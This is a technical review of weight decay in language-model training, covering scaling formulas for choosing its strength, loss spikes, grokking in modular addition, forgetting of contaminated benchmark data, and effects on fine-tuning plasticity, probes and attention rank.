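D'Angelo and colleagues argue instead that weight decay helps by changing the course of training. They found that it lowered training loss in language models, which is good evidence for their view. If decay only limited overfitting, the network would fit its training data less closely, and training loss should rise.

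Both effects can be real, and which one matters seems to depend on the number of passes through the data (epochs). In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained some models with 1 billion weights for one epoch on 96 billion different tokens, and others of the same size for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. In both settings, they compared training with and without weight decay, for ordinary left-to-right models and for masked diffusion models.

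When training lasted a single epoch, weight decay helped neither the ordinary models nor the diffusion models, and training converged faster without it. Over 96 epochs, removing decay made the ordinary models much worse, as measured by loss on new text and by benchmarks. Removing it harmed the diffusion models much less, though they still had better final results with decay. One likely reason is that different tokens are hidden each time a diffusion model sees a text, so the prediction task changes even when the text is repeated.

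Without decay, the weights grew larger in all of these experiments. This did no visible harm in the single-epoch runs, which processed the same total number of tokens, so larger weights alone can't explain the damage after 96 epochs. Overfitting is the more plausible cause. But 96 epochs is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show how many repetitions it takes before decay matters.

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay helped in single-epoch training, while Ni and colleagues found no benefit. These results appear to conflict, but Ni and colleagues compared decay with no decay rather than testing a range of strengths, and a poorly matched strength could easily be worse than none. The safest reading is that decay protects against overfitting when a model sees the same data many times. In a single pass, it mainly affects the training dynamics, and its value depends on the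 other settings.

Anyone unsure which case applies can train two small models, one with decay and one without, and compare their losses on the training data and on new text. If decay raises the training loss but lowers the loss on new text, it is limiting overfitting. If it lowers both, it is improving the training process.

### Weights as a running average

The dynamics view leads to a method for choosing the strength. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, build on an observation by Wang and Aitchison that AdamW's weights are a running average of past updates. Rewriting the AdamW step makes this visible:

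$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

The new weights are a mixture of the old weights and the latest update, with the update making up a share $\eta\lambda$. Each later step multiplies that update's influence by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps about 37% of it remains. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, that takes 10,000 steps.

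Stronger decay shortens the average. A long average smooths out noise from individual batches, but it also retains updates calculated for weights that have since changed. A short average follows recent data more closely, but the model may forget some of the early data. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because each new update depends on the current weights, whereas the inputs to a true running average are independent of the result.

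To compare runs of different lengths, they divide the averaging time by the total number of steps. With $B$ tokens per batch and $D$ training tokens, a run has $D/B$ steps, so the timescale is

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

A timescale of 0.2 means the averaging time is a fifth of the run. Because the learning rate changes during training, $\tau$ is calculated using the peak learning rate.

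The best timescale turned out to depend on the number of tokens per parameter. Across their experiments, they trained about 400 models with between 111 million and 3.3 billion weights, at ratios from 20 to 1,280. For most combinations of model size, data and batch size, they tried decay strengths in steps of a factor of two. They then plotted loss against timescale, fitted a curve and took its lowest point. The optima follow a power law,

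$$\tau_{\text{best}} = 1.084\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.527}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. Rearranging the definition of the timescale gives the recommended decay:

$$\lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{B}{\eta\, D\, \tau_{\text{best}}}$$

The law also fitted four runs they had kept out of the calculation. One of these, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 tokens per parameter, needed 1,000 times as much computation as their smallest run.

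### A worked example

Take a model with 1 billion weights, a batch of 1 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.001. At 20 tokens per parameter it trains on 20 billion tokens, which takes 20,000 steps. The calculation then has two parts:

1. The best timescale is 1.084 × 20⁻⁰·⁵²⁷, or about 0.224.
2. The recommended decay is 1,000,000 / (0.001 × 20,000,000,000 × 0.224), or about 0.22.

Repeating this at 200 tokens per parameter gives a decay of about 0.075, lower by a factor of three.

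| | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 200 billion |
| Training steps | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Best timescale, as a share of the run | 0.224 | 0.066 |
| Averaging time in steps | about 4,500 | about 13,300 |
| Recommended decay | 0.22 | 0.075 |

The longer run has ten times the data but an averaging time only three times as long. Wang and Aitchison had recommended keeping the timescale constant, which would cut the decay by the full factor of ten, to 0.022. With these settings the customary 0.1 is too weak for the shorter run and slightly too strong for the longer one. It would be right at about 110 tokens per parameter. (The paper also prints the exponent as −0.520, which would change these recommendations by less than 4%.)

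If the batch size doubles and nothing else changes, the weight decay should double too. This holds only up to the critical batch size, the point at which reaching a given loss takes twice the minimum amount of data. Bergsma and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch size of roughly 5 million tokens for the shorter run, so the batch of 1 million is well below the limit.

The correct decay setting depends on the version of AdamW. Common versions, including PyTorch's, multiply the decay strength by the learning rate, as the formula assumes. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version applies decay independently of the learning rate, so the correct setting for the shorter run is 0.001 × 0.22, or 0.00022. Entering 0.22 in that version would remove 22% of every weight at every step.

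### How much the formula helps

Tuning weight decay improves the loss modestly. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-weight model on 20 tokens per parameter and compared the default decay of 0.1 with the best value for each batch size. At a batch size of about half a million tokens, the loss was 2.563 either way. At 16.5 million tokens, tuning the decay lowered it from 2.923 to 2.891. Across runs of a smaller model with different random seeds, the loss had a standard deviation below 0.003, so the largest gains are clearly real, but some smaller gains may be noise.

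They also tried keeping decay at 0.1 and tuning the learning rate instead. Tuning the decay gave a lower loss at six of eight batch sizes, the same loss at one and a higher loss at one. The best decay value was also easier to predict because it rose in proportion to the batch size, whereas training became unstable once the learning rate passed a certain point.

All the evidence comes from one dataset, one context length and one learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises for the first tenth of training and then falls steadily to zero. The learning rate was tuned on a small model and scaled down for wider ones. The constant 1.084 is therefore provisional for other set-ups. A better procedure is to find the best decay for a small model on the real data, convert it into a timescale, and extrapolate on the basis that the timescale is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of tokens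 per parameter. A short test at half and double the recommended decay would then show whether the estimate is close.

The formula also optimises only the loss at the end of pretraining, so stronger decay may be worthwhile if it makes the model easier to fine-tune. Not every weight needs decay. Bergsma and colleagues follow standard practice in exempting the weights inside normalisation layers, and Apte also exempts the tables that convert between tokens and vectors.

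### Scaling decay with the learning rate

The open mixture-of-experts models in Apte's list use Muon rather than AdamW for most of their weights. Muon accumulates the gradients for each weight matrix, then adjusts the accumulated matrix as a whole so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. As in AdamW, decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$.

Apte proposes to shrink the decay further as the learning rate falls. The new multiplier is

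$$1 - \frac{\eta^2}{\eta_{\max}}\lambda$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate. At the peak, the old and new rules are identical. When the learning rate has fallen to half its peak, the new rule applies half as much decay as the old one, and at a tenth of the peak it applies a tenth as much.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single weight and plain gradient descent. Let the loss be ½(w − 1)², which has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 1, and let the decay be 0.1. The gradient is w − 1, so each step changes the weight by

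$$-\eta\,(w - 1) - 0.1\,\eta\, w$$

The weight stops moving when (w − 1) + 0.1w = 0, which gives w = 1/1.1, or 0.909. The learning rate multiplies both terms, so lowering it slows the weight's movement but leaves the resting point at 0.909. Under the scaled rule, the resting point rises from 0.909 at the peak learning rate to 0.952 at half the peak and 0.990 at a tenth, and it approaches 1 as the learning rate approaches zero.

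Under plain gradient descent, a penalty on squared weights is supposed to bring the weight to exactly 0.909. Stopping there, short of the training minimum, is desirable if decay is meant to prevent overfitting, but it is an unwanted side effect if decay is meant to improve the training dynamics. The case for scaled decay is therefore strongest in single-epoch training, where overfitting is less of a concern.

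Apte proves that plain gradient descent and Muon keep the same long-run guarantees with scaled decay as with no decay. The proofs assume that training continues indefinitely, with learning rates that add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Real runs stop, often with the learning rate still at a tenth of its peak, so evidence that scaled decay works in practice has to come from experiments.

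Those experiments used mixture-of-experts models with 8 experts, 2 of them active for each token. Both rules used a decay strength of 0.1 and the same learning rates, and training ran for 600 to 650 tokens per active weight. The saving is how many fewer steps the scaled rule took to match the standard rule's best loss on held-out text.

| Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Best loss, standard | Best loss, scaled | Saving in steps |
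|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 30 million | 18 billion | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
| 265 million | 95 million | 58 billion | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
| 520 million | 180 million | 117 billion | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932 million | 310 million | 197 billion | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

With the scaled rule, the largest model took 264,000 steps to reach the loss it reached after 374,000 steps with the standard rule. That is nearly 30% fewer steps, but the difference in final loss was only 0.045. Loss falls slowly near the end of a long run, so a small difference in loss can correspond to many steps. The reduction in steps tended to grow with model size, but the difference in loss did not.

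The main weakness is that neither rule's decay strength was tuned. Scaling changes the total amount of decay as well as its timing. In these runs, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so the scaled rule applies about 27% less decay overall, ignoring warm-up. The standard rule might therefore achieve part of the gain at a lower strength. A fair test would try several strengths under each rule and compare the best results.

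The largest model is also far smaller than a frontier model, and Apte leaves the effect on later fine-tuning to future work. The rule has some independent support. Defazio had already proposed it for a different reason, to counter the growth of gradients late in training. Thinking Machines Lab used decay proportional to the square of the learning rate to train its model Inkling with Muon. It reported that the overall size of the weights stayed stable, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the 30% saving.

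### Loss spikes

Sudden jumps in the training loss can be a sign of too much decay, especially in networks with normalisation layers. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size. If all the weights feeding into it halve, the layer cancels the change and the network's output stays the same. Decay can therefore shrink these weights a lot without immediately affecting the loss.

The next gradient step is dangerous when a set of weights has a small norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), because a step of a given length changes the direction of the weights far more than it would if the norm were large. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) shows that the curvature of the loss with respect to these weights grows with the inverse square of their norm, so halving the norm quadruples the curvature.

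Gradient descent can tolerate only so much curvature. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, the step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. Combining this limit with the inverse-square rule gives the smallest safe norm:

$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the squared norm times the curvature, a quantity that stays constant as the weights shrink. Suppose the norm is 10, the curvature 500 and the learning rate 0.001. Then $\eta h$ is 0.5, which is safe, and $\rho$ is 50,000, so $c^*$ is 5. By the time decay has halved the norm, the curvature has reached 2,000 and $\eta h$ is exactly 2.

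Li and colleagues predict spikes using a version of this threshold based on the curvature in the direction of the gradient. Across 100 random seeds for each setting, 606 of the 615 instabilities they recorded came after the norm of some layer had fallen below its threshold. Brief drops below the threshold often do no harm, and they discarded any shorter than 200 steps in their analysis of small image classifiers. Increasing weight decay did not produce the same spikes in similar classifiers without normalisation layers.

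Li and colleagues also trained a transformer with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens, using decay strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. Spikes became more frequent as decay increased. Exempting the feed-forward blocks from decay reduced the spikes and lowered the loss. Both non-zero strengths are well above the usual 0.1, so the experiment is a reason for caution about strong decay, but not evidence against ordinary settings. Transformers only approximately satisfy the assumption that rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, and they do not claim that their exact threshold applies to transformers.

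An unusual batch of data or a high learning rate can also cause a spike, so a spike alone doesn't prove that decay is the cause. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the spike and skipping the batch that preceded it can test whether that batch was responsible. If the spike returns, the next test is to restart with weaker decay from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the norms had fallen far, because the weights would already be small just before the spike.

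### Shrinking and growing weights

A problem can appear in the size of the weights before it appears in the loss. Apte tracked the root-mean-square weight, a measure of the typical size of a weight, in the 932-million-weight model. Under standard decay it peaked early and then fell by about 60%, to 0.029. Under scaled decay it settled at about 0.16, more than five times as high.

Muon's updates tend to increase the size of the weights, while decay reduces it. The size falls because, as the learning rate drops, the effect of the updates weakens faster than standard decay does, which keeps lowering the size at which the two balance. Under the scaled rule, both weaken at about the same rate.

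A steady decline in the norm is therefore normal when weight decay is constant and the learning rate is falling, and the model in which Apte observed it still trained successfully. The decline is more worrying if it continues while the learning rate is constant, or if one layer shrinks much faster than the others and spikes follow.

If decay is too weak, the weights can grow too large. Ni and colleagues found that weights consistently grew without decay, and they warn that this can cause numerical errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers. If the scores a model gives to possible next tokens grow into that range, scores of 200.2 and 199.8 both round to 200, and the model can no longer rank one token above the other.

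Engineers can catch both problems by logging the norm of each weight matrix, along with the learning rate and the loss, from the start of training. The norms take little time to compute, and engineers investigating a run later can compare them layer by layer with those of a healthy run.

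## Checking what weight decay changed in the trained model

Weight decay can change what a model remembers and how it responds to further training, even when the final loss is almost the same. Logs of the loss and the weight norms show whether training ran smoothly, but only tests on the finished model can show whether it learned general rules or memorised its examples, and which training data it has since forgotten.

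### Memorising first, generalising later

The clearest evidence comes from modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number P. With P = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers often use P = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They train a small network on some of the sums and test it on the rest, so a network that has only memorised its training sums fails the test.

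In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on small tasks like this could go from chance to perfect accuracy on new cases long after they had fitted the training data. They called this delayed jump grokking. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before they generalised.

*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) illustrates a typical run. Training accuracy is almost perfect within 1,000 epochs, test accuracy stays low until about epoch 4,000, and the network has generalised by epoch 8,000. If training stopped at epoch 3,000, the network would have memorised a list of sums, and its training loss would already be close to zero.

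### The algorithm the network learns

Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes after the jump, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The number $a$ sits at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the standard identities:

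$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of P, so the highest-scoring answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by P.

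On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420, or 60 degrees after a full turn, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is only slightly lower. On a second circle where each hour is 150 degrees, the right answer also scores 1, but the neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from the two circles are added, the right answer gets 2, the neighbours get 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers (0 and 4) get 1. Using several frequencies therefore widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

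Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, checked for this structure in networks with one hidden layer, trained on 70% of the sums for P = 113. They broke each neuron's weights down into frequency components and measured how concentrated they were. The measure is 1 if the weights consist of a single component and ½ if two components contribute equally, as the sine and cosine of one frequency would. It averaged 0.43 in networks that had grokked and 0.53 in networks that had learned without a long delay. Both kinds of training led to the same features, so grokking does not indicate that a network has learned anything special.

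### Why decay favours the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to using a general rule by the size of the weights each requires. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of training examples grows, whereas the weights a general rule requires stay the same size. Weight decay penalises large weights, so with enough data it favours the rule.

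Storing one answer out of 113 takes 6.8 bits, so memorising 70% of the sums takes about 61,000 bits and memorising 35% takes half as much. Storing the positions of the 113 numbers on a few circles takes the same space in both cases. Bits are only a stand-in here for the size of the weights, but the argument fits Power's observation that smaller training sets delay generalisation, since a shorter list of sums takes fewer bits to memorise.

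A solution with a lower weight-decay penalty matters only if training can reach it. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) shows how weight decay leads training to such a solution, using an example small enough to work out by hand. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, but only the weights 1 and 1 perform addition in general.

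The weights start at −1 and 1. Because both inputs are 1, each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so it can change their sum but not their difference. The gradient quickly brings the sum to 2, with the weights at about 0 and 2. The training loss is now almost zero, but the model's answer to 3 + 5 is 10. Weight decay shrinks the difference by a fixed proportion at each step until the weights are nearly equal and the model answers 8.

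Stronger decay makes the model generalise sooner but less accurately. Decay ten times weaker takes ten times as long to close the gap, but stronger decay pulls the sum further below 2. In Muşat's version of the penalty, the weights settle at 0.995 for a strength of 0.01 and at 0.909 for a strength of 0.2.

Muşat proves that larger networks behave in the same way when the learning rate and the decay are both very small. Once the training loss reaches zero, the loss only keeps the network close to the set of weights that fit the data perfectly, and the network moves within that set towards smaller norms. The proof covers squared-error loss and networks with enough weights to memorise all their training data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a similar result for a wider range of losses. In this analysis, the network first trains as though there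 were no decay, then starts to drift slowly towards smaller weights after a time proportional to one over the decay strength.

These proofs explain why the norm falls, but the network with the smallest norm may not have learned the right rule. Suppose the single training example were meant to teach "double the first number", which needs the weights 2 and 0. Decay would still lead to 1 and 1, and the model would be wrong on almost every new input. Decay helps a network generalise when the right rule also has small weights, as addition does.

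### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, so falling norms do not cause all grokking. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite several examples, including experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked under negative decay, which makes the weights larger. They also cite an analysis of simple linear models by Levi and colleagues, in which test loss lags behind training loss merely because it converges more slowly.

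This objection does not refute the proofs, which show that decay can cause a delayed improvement without ruling out other causes. One candidate is the slingshot mechanism, in which the last layer's weights grow until the loss spikes and the network moves to a different region of parameter space. These spikes disappear when decay is present. Another candidate is rounding error, which can reduce the gradient to zero once the scores for the possible answers become extreme. Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that several mechanisms may operate at different stages of the same run.

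The size of the starting weights also affects grokking. Manning-Coe and colleagues turned grokking on and off by multiplying the starting weights by a constant while leaving the regularisation unchanged. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between training and test loss when weights are large, because many large-weight networks fit the training data but few of them generalise. By this account, weight decay has to shrink larger starting weights further before the network generalises. *Omnigrok* also produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules in a slightly non-standard set-up, but the effect was weaker, so there is no reason to wait for a dramatic late jump in ordinary training.

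Decay does seem decisive in some settings. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, reports that small networks grokked in all 24 runs with decay and in none of the 24 without it. One task was to track how deeply nested a sequence of brackets is. When Xu removed decay from a network that had already learned to do this, its test accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.3%, so decay was needed to learn the rule but not to keep it. The models are tiny and the work is by a single author, but removing decay after learning is a useful intervention to copy.

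Whether a run used weight decay is therefore poor evidence of whether the model memorised or generalised. The check is to hold back examples before training and compare each saved checkpoint's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the training examples. Later checkpoints still need testing after a good result, because some networks lose the ability to generalise after grokking. Bertolotti and Cazzola credit this finding to Prakash and Martin, who call this loss anti-grokking.

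Stronger decay can also change how the network encodes what it has learned. Manning-Coe and colleagues raised decay tenfold, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, and combined it with small starting weights. They could then remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. But the measure of frequency concentration fell by almost a factor of ten, so the circles had begun to break down. With decay another 30% stronger, the networks learned nothing.

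### How much of an early update survives

Decay also wears away what the network learned early in training. In the running-average view of AdamW, each step multiplies the influence of every earlier update by one minus the learning rate times the decay strength. The learning rate changes during a run, so this factor differs from step to step. With $\eta_i$ for the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ for the decay strength, the update from step $t$ has shrunk by the end of a run of $T$ steps to the fraction

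$$c_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call this product the cumulative weight decay. When $\eta\lambda$ is small, it is close to $e^{-\lambda\bar\eta n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the update and $\bar\eta$ is the average learning rate over those steps.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the old weights by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, the fraction left is 0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the learning rate instead falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over those steps, its average is half as large and about 22% is left. The calculation therefore needs the whole schedule, because using only the peak learning rate would overstate the loss.

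The same calculation gives how much of the random starting weights remains after training. In the previous section's worked example, a model with 1 billion weights is trained on either 20 or 200 tokens per parameter, with the decay recommended for each. If the learning rate rises over the first tenth of the run and then falls steadily to zero, about 11% of each weight's starting value remains after the shorter run and about 0.05% after the longer one.

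A model may still remember the data behind an early update when only a small fraction of that update remains, because every later gradient depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. It may also have forgotten the data even if the fraction is large, since later updates may have cancelled the early one. Experiments are needed to establish how the product relates to actual forgetting.

### Planting test questions and watching them fade

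Bordt and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights on web text into which they had inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12 or 144 times, and another 10,000 questions never appeared. The gap in accuracy between inserted and unseen questions measures how much a model retained of the inserted ones. This gap was large when the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter with the questions spread evenly through training.

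| Weights | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

More data reduced the gap. For questions seen 12 times, the smallest model had a gap of 18 percentage points at 40 tokens per parameter and no detectable gap at 300.

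To measure forgetting directly, the researchers inserted the questions only between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, then continued training on clean text. After another 20 tokens per parameter, the model still did better on all the inserted questions. After 100, this advantage was gone, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, so new data is an important part of forgetting. Repeated questions also had a stronger effect on the model when they were spread evenly across training than when they were concentrated near the end.

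They then repeated the continued training with four strengths of decay. The model forgot faster with stronger decay, and always faster than the cumulative decay product predicted. They tracked the forgetting for 62,500 steps at a decay of 0.1, but needed only 120 steps at the strongest setting. This suggests that the product is an upper limit on how much of an example survives, at least for benchmark questions.

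OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, showed similar forgetting at a larger scale. Inserting four benchmarks four times each into the training data of a partly trained copy raised its accuracy on them by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. Two of the benchmarks then showed no significant difference, and the other two showed a difference of about 2 points. The 1-billion-weight version forgot along almost the same curve when tokens were counted per weight, so the larger model, with 5.9 times as many weights, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much.

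For complete training runs, Bordt and colleagues could only calculate the product. They estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, roughly a trillion tokens. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate the first 10%, assuming that Meta used a weight decay of 0.1.

These estimates apply to individual examples. Grammar and common facts appear throughout training, so later updates keep reinforcing them, but a rare fact that appeared only in the first months of training isn't reinforced this way.

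Weight decay also explains only part of the forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues switched it off, the models still forgot, but somewhat more slowly. The difference was clearest for questions seen 144 times. New gradient updates evidently overwrite old ones even without decay, so reducing decay will not by itself preserve what a model learned from early data.

The product should not be used as evidence that a model has forgotten private information. The experiments covered only exact copies of benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings or details that identify a person may be forgotten at a different rate. The safer check is to insert marked examples at known points in training, keep a matched set out of the data, and compare the model's results on the two sets at the end. If it is too late to do that, the product can still help identify which stretches of the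 training data to test first.

### Learning new tasks after pretraining

Forgetting some of its old data may help a model adapt to new data. Plasticity is how well a trained model learns new tasks with further training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* by pretraining models that differed only in weight decay, fine-tuning each one in the same way and comparing the results.

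Their main tests were six sets of reasoning problems, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. In the table, the best decay after fine-tuning is the one with the best average result across these six sets.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay values tried in pretraining | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10 values from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
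| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10 values from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 11 values from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five rows, the best decay for fine-tuning was higher than the best for pretraining loss, and in all five it was above the usual 0.1. For two of the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best value was 1.0, the highest tried, so the true optimum could be higher. For the OLMo model at 20 tokens per parameter, the previous section's formula gives about 0.78, close to the measured 0.6 for pretraining loss. At 140 tokens per parameter it gives about 0.31, although 0.1 did better. The longer run used a different learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of that error.

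In the last row, the model trained with decay at 0.1 finished pretraining with a validation loss of 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, both models with higher loss beat the 0.1 model. Choosing a base model by pretraining loss alone would therefore have meant picking the worst of the three for these problems.

Before fine-tuning, however, the models trained with higher decay did worse on five general benchmarks. The three models' average accuracy was 61%, 60% and 56% respectively, so a decay of 0.3 lowered it by about one point and a decay of 1.0 by five. Han and colleagues also found that the more plastic models sometimes lost more of their earlier ability during fine-tuning. The lower decay could still be the better choice for a model that will be used without much further training.

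The advantage of stronger decay held across different pretraining learning rates, and across different learning rates, batch sizes and decay values in fine-tuning. It also appeared on tests of language understanding and safety. But the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the best decay value fell as training grew longer. Many developers now train for far more than 140 tokens per parameter, where the advantage may shrink or disappear.

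### Probes and attention matrices

To look for an explanation, Han and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at each layer, one to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and another to sort news articles into four topics. Probe accuracy generally rose with weight decay, in every layer and in all five groups of models. Fine-tuning may be easier when the information is already in a form that a simple classifier can use.

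After Xu's network for nested brackets had grokked, stronger weight decay made the depth of nesting harder to read with a linear probe. The probe explained 99% of the variation in depth without decay, 85% at a decay of 1 and 71% at 2. A small non-linear probe explained 99% at all three settings, so the network still held the information but encoded it differently.

The two results come from very different models and tasks, and neither is a general rule about weight decay. They do show why it is worth training both a linear and a non-linear probe. If the linear probe gets worse and the non-linear one doesn't, the network has probably changed how it encodes the information rather than lost it.

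Attention matrices are a second place to look. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and a low-rank matrix acts along only a few. Han and colleagues count how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 95% of the sum of all of them, then divide that count by the total number of singular values. Values of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 score 0.8 because four of the five are needed, while values of 10, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.4 because two are enough.

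Kobayashi and colleagues had argued that decay should lower the rank of the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the two matrices an attention head uses to decide how much each position counts. Decay acts on the two matrices separately. Suppose the product has strength $s = qk$ in one direction, where $q$ and $k$ are the factors from each matrix. For a given $s$, the penalty $q^2 + k^2$ is smallest when both factors equal $\sqrt{s}$, which makes it $2s$. The pull on $s$ is therefore constant, whereas the pull from a direct penalty on $s^2$ would fade as $s$ approached zero. Weak directions disappear unless the training data keeps restoring them.

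Han and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the attention matrices, but the effect was smaller than Kobayashi and colleagues had observed in smaller experiments. At the usual decay of 0.1, the matrices were almost full-rank. At 1.0, the rank of the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ fell by about half, while the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determines what a head copies, stayed close to full rank. In the Llama models, the rank of this second product collapsed only above 1.0, where performance also dropped sharply.

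Anyone who plans to compress a model's attention matrices should measure their rank first, because ordinary weight decay may not have lowered it.

Han and colleagues also compared the trained model's loss on its training data with its loss on new text. In the OLMo models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap shrank steadily as decay increased, which fits Bordt's finding that decay speeds up forgetting. All of these internal changes accompany better fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show which of them causes the improvement. Only the effect of decay is well established, because decay was the only setting that differed between the models.

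### How many features the network represents

Decay might also affect superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this in a toy network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The input has 1,000 features, most of them absent from any one example, and the narrow layer has between 10 and 100 dimensions. In the basic version, the second most common feature appears half as often as the most common, the third appears a third as often, and so on.

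The network computes

$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ the compressed version, $y$ the reconstruction and $b$ a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its row is longer than ½, which works well because most rows end up with a length near either 0 or 1.

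The experiments varied the decay from −1 to 1. Positive values are ordinary decay, and negative values push each row towards a length of 1. With negative decay, the network represented nearly all the features, with overlapping directions. With strong positive decay, it represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and ignored the rest. Changing the decay moved the network between these two outcomes, even when the experiments changed how quickly the features became rare.

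Weight decay mostly removes rare features. Suppose a network with 39 dimensions keeps only the 39 most common features out of 1,000. It has lost 96% of the features, but the ones it kept account for 57% of all feature appearances, so an average score would greatly understate the damage.

Decay may not do the same to a language model. The toy network has no attention or feed-forward layers, and it reproduces its input instead of predicting the next token. It also minimises squared error, which treats small wrong outputs differently from the loss that language models use. Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and found strong superposition in all of them, which the models had reached without needing negative decay.

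Liu and colleagues did not establish why. One suggestion is that a language model has more than enough dimensions to keep the overlaps between its tokens small. In a space with n dimensions, at most about n²/2 directions can have equally small overlaps with one another. With 4,096 dimensions, that limit is over 8 million, far more than a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires. In a toy network with 39 dimensions, the limit is below 800, so its 1,000 features cannot all have equally small overlaps.

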